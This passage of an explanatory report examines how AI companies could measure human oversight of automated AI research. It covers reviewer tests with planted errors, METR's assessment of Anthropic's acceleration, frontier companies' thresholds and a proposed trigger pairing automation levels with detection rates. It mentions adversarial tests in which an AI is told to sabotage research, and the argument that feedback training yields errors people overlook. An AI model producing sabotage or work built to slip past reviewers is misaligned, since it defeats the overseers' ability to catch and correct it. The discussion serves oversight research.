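Measuring d′ also requires enough sound cases. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, reviewers who catch half of the faulty cases and wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones have a d′ of 1.645, with a standard error of about 0.25. Most of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which is estimated from about five false alarms. With 400 sound cases, the standard error falls to 0.16.

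### Relating scores to practice

Repeated tests would allow a company to estimate how fast skill fades and what keeps it up. Gan and Gan propose fitting the relationship

next skill = *q* × current skill + gains from practice and training,

where *q* is the share of skill that survives from one test to the next. The company would compare each person's scores with records of recent hands-on work, such as hours spent debugging without an agent or the number of reviews completed before seeing the AI's comments. Job titles and attendance at courses are poor substitutes, because they don't show whether anyone practised.

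Chance can make forgetting look faster than it is. A reviewer who gets easy cases in one quarter will probably score lower in the next, even if their skill hasn't changed. Gan and Gan suggest correcting for this by splitting each test into two independent halves and using one half's score to adjust for random error in the other.

People who are good at debugging may choose to do more of it, so a link between practice and high scores would not prove that practice preserves skill. To test whether it does, the company could assign extra unaided work at random. Gan and Gan also propose introducing a new checker to teams in random order, so that teams still waiting for it serve as a comparison. If unaided scores fell after teams received the checker, and extra training prevented the fall, this would be good evidence for their explanation. If scores stayed level even though people practised less,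 skill in that task may not fade much.

### Records of time and defects

The time-tracking software that Chan and colleagues suggest could collect the practice records automatically. It would use AI to sort a researcher's on-screen activity into categories, such as writing code, designing experiments, directing agents or reviewing their output. The company would report the average and median share of time spent on each. This would show whether researchers still do any debugging themselves, but the software would not record thinking done away from the computer and could not distinguish careful reading from a document left open. Staff may object to being watched, so Chan and colleagues stress that a company would have to address privacy first.

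Review can take longer without being more careful. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a study of 4,335 proposed code changes at companies that used automated review. Developers acted on many of the AI's comments, but they also reported faulty and irrelevant ones, and changes took longer to close on average. Time records are therefore more useful alongside a measure of the errors reviewers missed.

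The defect records that Chan and colleagues propose would provide that measure. The company would also record how much AI helped each reviewer and how serious each defect was. It could then compare defect rates across levels of review.

Companies review risky work more closely, so simply comparing defect rates between closely reviewed and skimmed changes could mislead. Suppose 6% of closely reviewed changes later turn out to be defective, compared with 2% of skimmed ones. Close review may still be catching most errors if the changes that received it were much harder. To measure its effect, the company could take similar changes and randomly choose which ones to review closely.

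Planted-error tests measure how well reviewers find errors when they know they are being tested, while defect records show how well they do in ordinary work. If reviewers find 80% of planted errors but still miss many serious defects in ordinary work, they probably lack time or attention more than skill, so more training would not help much. If they do badly on both, the company has to rebuild their skill or give the agents less freedom. Companies can also run adversarial tests, in which they instruct an AI system to sabotage research in a closed environment and measure how often their oversight catches the sabotage.

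Planted errors may be easier to find than agents' real mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback rewards AI for research that looks correct to people, so the errors that remain are likely to be ones people overlook. Reviewers could therefore score well on invented errors and still miss real ones. A company can partly address this by using its defect records to plant the agents' past mistakes in the next quarter's test, including those its reviewers originally missed.

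## Outside assessments, thresholds and reporting

A company that tests its own reviewers also chooses which results to publish. Outside evaluators have less reason to flatter the company, but they need access to its records and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that speed came from AI. The evaluators had more access to records and staff than usual.

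METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal figures on training methods, computing power and headcount, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. But Lorica notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

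METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that AI development was going about twice as quickly as a year ago, omitting that the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Work that is harder to score, such as choosing a research direction, may have sped up less.

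### How METR measured the pace

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The Epoch index assumes that a model's expected result on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply results improve as capability rises. Researchers estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together, which lets them compare two models tested on different benchmarks if enough other models link those benchmarks. When the best models get nearly everything right on an old benchmark, a harder one can extend the scale.

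Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong commenter who redrew the chart puts the trend at 29 points a year (dprkay, 2026). If that is the recent pace, the earlier one was about 15 points a year.

Like the levels of automation, the index has no natural unit, so "twice as fast" only means twice as fast on this scale. A different way of combining the same benchmarks could make the recent gains look larger or smaller.

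The confidence interval also covers only one way of analysing the data, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the company's later gains, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, and no lasting change in pace. That explanation is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included.

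A jump and a faster pace imply very different gains for the following year. Suppose a company normally gains 15 points a year, and one unusually large model adds another 10. The gain of 25 looks like a 1.7-fold acceleration, but the company gains only 15 the next year. METR rejected the idea that Anthropic's data show only a jump. However, dprkay found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data well. That acceleration is still substantial but smaller than METR's main estimate.

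### AI's share of the acceleration

A faster pace could come from more computing power, more staff, better training methods or more help from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this guess substantially uncertain. It also thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

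If the pace is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, then AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) derive the same figure from METR's estimates. With the same 80% share, METR's outer figures of 1.3 and 3 would mean that AI alone had raised the pace to between 1.24 and 2.6 times the old rate.

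The 80% is the weakest of the published numbers because outsiders can't follow the reasoning behind it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Cotra, the removed evidence included the reasons for crediting AI. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

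METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that the public case is weaker than the private one, but not by how much. Even the full evidence would not settle the question, since METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

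### What Davidson and a sceptic conclude

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes between two things people might infer from the doubling. Davidson now finds it much more likely that AI will soon fully automate AI research. Davidson's view has moved only moderately on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after full automation even if computing power stays fixed.

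An explosion would need a feedback loop in which more capable models supply more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces still more capable models. Davidson thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that better models add a lot of labour. The findings are weaker evidence that labour alone can raise the total effort, because researchers also need computing power for experiments.

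Davidson thinks the data rule out the strictest view of that bottleneck, on which extra labour is useless without extra computing power, because the pace roughly doubled while growth in computing power did not speed up. The bottleneck could still appear later, once agents have many more ideas than the company has the computing power to test. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

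The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that has run since 2024, gives a different explanation for the doubling. OpenAI's pace of progress on the Epoch index also roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to be the cause, and the usual explanation is large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's pace did not change then but doubled in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later.

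This would help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes all developers, since the earlier period would already contain much of OpenAI's speed-up. It also fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. But it does not explain why METR, after seeing the internal data, credits AI with most of the acceleration now.

A new training method that arrives late should raise the pace once and then leave it steady, while growing help from AI should keep raising it. In one year of noisy scores, a steeper straight line looks too much like the start of a curve to tell them apart. Another year of scores might make the difference clear, especially if Anthropic also published how much its researchers rely on agents.

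### How companies turn evidence into thresholds

A company that wants to act on such estimates has to choose what to measure, what to compare it with, and how large a change counts. Anthropic makes these choices in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold for automated research. Either a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the pace of progress doubles, so that one year brings as much "as one would see in two years at baseline".

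Anthropic compares the pace of progress with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest extended progress it observed before AI helped much. If that fastest period was 20% above the earlier average, a pace of twice the average is only 1.67 times that fastest pace. METR's estimate of about two therefore doesn't automatically meet the threshold. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

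Anthropic's earlier wording referred to compressing two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic clarified this in version 3.1 because it could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Researchers have to become much more than twice as productive to double the rate of progress, and Cotra estimates how much more.

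Capabilities improve through better methods and through larger training runs. If training runs supply a share *c* of normal progress and don't speed up, methods must improve faster by a factor of

(2 − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

to double the total. That is 2.5 if *c* is a third and 3 if it is a half, which matches Cotra's range of about 2.5 to 3. If discovering better methods depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or about 6 to 9 times. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. This is between Redwood Research's 5.3 and Anthropic's own figure of around 40.

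Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which Cotra takes as support. This support is weak because people have greatly overestimated their gains before. Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, but did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own thresholds. The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Companies revise these policies often, so the wording of either may change.

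| Company | Threshold for partial automation or speed | Threshold for full automation or much greater speed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Progress at twice the baseline, with automation plausibly a substantial cause | A model that could replace all research staff at competitive cost |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Help equal to giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
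| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | A model that could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

OpenAI's lower threshold is probably the easiest to reach. Giving every researcher a capable assistant might make research somewhat faster without coming close to the tenfold uplift in Cotra's calculation. OpenAI's upper threshold for speed is five times the old pace, which is much harder to reach than Anthropic's threshold of twice the old pace. Google DeepMind's phrase "substantially faster" leaves more to the company's judgment, since two evaluators with the same data could disagree about whether 1.5 times is substantial.

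Reaching a threshold also has different consequences at each company. OpenAI said in its April 2025 framework that if it reached the upper level, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety plans, when it reaches its automated-research threshold. The plans Zinner describes include recording critical development activity and using AI to search those records for concerning behaviour by staff or AI systems.

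In its roadmap of 19 October, Anthropic planned to produce a policy framework on the speed of AI development by 15 January 2027, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### A plausible crossing at low risk

METR found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it also examined the next report, from August. The public version of that report, *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026), put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2.

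METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it thought the public version understated the speed. "Less than two" could mean 1.97 or 1.1, so a reader can't use it to judge whether a threshold is near.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the early-warning threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

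These conclusions are compatible because the risk depends on what the July models could do and how well Anthropic controlled them, while the threshold depends on how quickly more capable models will follow. A warning that came only once the existing models were dangerous would leave no time to prepare.

Anthropic's position changed quickly that autumn. In the prospectus for a planned share sale, filed on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, it judged that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the judgment uncertain. The next day, it said it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not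 on what it had observed from current ones.

The policy allows a determination based on expectation because evidence of acceleration arrives late. Benchmark scores show that research has sped up only after the research behind them is finished. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when, and its redactions kept METR from discussing forecasts for future models.

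### Human control is missing from the thresholds

None of these thresholds measures who makes the decisions at each stage of research. Two laboratories could cross Anthropic's threshold on the same day even if researchers at one approve every important step and researchers at the other read almost nothing their agents produce. A third might let agents choose and run experiments for weeks without a human decision, yet cross none of the thresholds because its research progresses at only 1.3 times the old pace.

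The thresholds for full automation have a similar gap, because they concern what a model could do rather than what a company uses it for. A company may keep people in charge of a model that could replace them, or hand their work to one that couldn't. Kirgis and colleagues' agents, for example, did all the engineering in projects whose conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. A company could have put such agents in charge of its experiments even though they met no threshold for a superhuman researcher.

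According to Zinner, Anthropic warned in its November filing that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up its work, to the point where people find those processes hard to understand and control. Under its policy, Anthropic would improve its records and monitoring only once a threshold based on speed or capability is met, but a company can lose that visibility at any speed.

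### An illustration of a paired trigger

A trigger for action could instead combine the level of automation in use with how well people check the work in tests. The version below is an illustration, as no company uses it and no experiment supports its exact numbers.

For each critical task, such as merging training code or analysing safety tests, the company would use its logs to record the level of automation. It would also run planted-error tests without the automated checker. Reviewers must detect a larger share of the errors at higher levels of automation, because people routinely see less of the work and so have fewer chances to notice problems.

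| How agents do the task | 1978 levels | Errors that reviewers must detect unaided |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action first | 1 to 5 | 30% |
| The action goes ahead unless someone objects, or a person gets a report afterwards | 6 and 7 | 50% |
| People get a report only if they ask or the system's own rules call for it | 8 to 10 | 70% |

A team passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is above the minimum and it raises false alarms on no more than 5% of sound work. A team that fails moves the task down to a lower level at which the team passes. If the team can't reach a detection rate of 30%, agents stop doing the task until the company finds better reviewers. Three hypothetical teams, all working twice as fast as before, show how the rule applies to merging code.

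| Team | Level in use | Errors detected out of 100 | Confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 45 | 35% to 55% | Continues |
| B | 7 | 45 | 35% to 55% | Restores approval before merging |
| C | 7 | 65 | 56% to 74% | Continues |

A threshold based only on speed would treat all three teams alike. One based only on automation would treat B and C alike, though C's reviewers would be much better at finding errors if the checker failed. Requiring the whole interval to be above the minimum also discourages small tests, because reviewers must detect a larger share of the errors to pass. At the 50% minimum, they need to detect 60 of 100 errors, or 18 of 25 (72%).

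The tests would take a lot of staff time. With 100 faulty and 400 sound cases at half an hour each, one task takes 250 hours a quarter. Five critical tasks would take 1,250 hours a quarter, or about two and a half people working full time. Teams could lose far more work than this when they fall back to a lower level of automation, and competitors without such a rule would avoid that loss.

Chance would also cause some false alarms. A team whose true detection rate is 60% would fail the 50% requirement almost half the time, because it would often find fewer than the 60 of 100 errors needed to pass. A team would need a true rate of about 66% to pass nine times in ten. Requiring two failures in a row would reduce unnecessary interruptions but leave a real problem in place for another quarter.

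The rule may also be too strict for good agents, which can make so few errors that the work is safer even if people miss most of them. A company could instead base the requirement on the number of missed errors. It would then need to know how many errors its agents make, which is hard to work out if its reviewers are bad at finding them.

Managers under pressure could game the rule by planting easy errors, sending only their best reviewers to the test, or having everyone practise the week before. They could add an approval button that staff press without reading, which would move a task from level 7 to level 5 on paper. They could also divide a risky task into small parts and leave the riskiest part off the list.

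An outside evaluator could prevent much of this by choosing the errors, the reviewers and the test dates, and by checking the logs to see whether reviewers opened the work they approved. The evaluator would need continuing access, because the company could prepare for a single visit. The rule would work best alongside a threshold for speed, because a company with excellent reviewers could still produce dangerous models faster than it could secure them.

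### Who should report what

Chan and colleagues recommend that companies and third parties, such as nonprofit research organizations, start tracking measures of automation, and that governments support them. This division makes sense because each has different access and powers. Only a company can count approvals in its logs or measure how its staff spend their time. Nonprofits can run capability tests and trials without the company's permission, and can check its internal figures if it gives them access. Governments can protect confidential data and define common measures so that different companies' figures are comparable.

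OpenAI's proposal is stronger because it would legally require companies to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly. But a requirement to report "progress" could let each company choose a flattering measure. One might report the share of its code that AI writes and another how long its agents run, and neither would have to reveal who approved the work. A useful law would specify the tasks, the four functions and the events to count, and would require companies to explain any change in method.

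Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some of this information private. Details of a new training method or a forecast for the next model could help competitors move faster, which would defeat part of the purpose of reporting. But the number of consecutive research phases completed without a human decision, or the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, reveals little about how to train a model. Companies could publish those figures and show the more sensitive evidence only to a regulator or evaluator.

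METR's arrangement with Anthropic suggests that when evidence stays private, whoever writes the public version should at least say that evidence is missing, what kind it is, and whether the conclusion depends on it. The August risk report suggests another rule, which is to give an estimate with its range instead of placing it above or below a threshold. Some critics want more disclosure. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should see METR's full report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

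California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. A company could mention automated research in these documents, but the act does not require it to report levels of automation, the share of its research done by AI, or how well its staff can check that work. As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted a law requiring companies to report this information.

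The public learned from a prospectus that Anthropic considered its threshold met. The company was preparing to sell shares and had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Because the prospectus was written for potential investors, it gave the determination without the evidence a safety regulator would need. Companies that aren't offering shares to the public don't have to file a prospectus.
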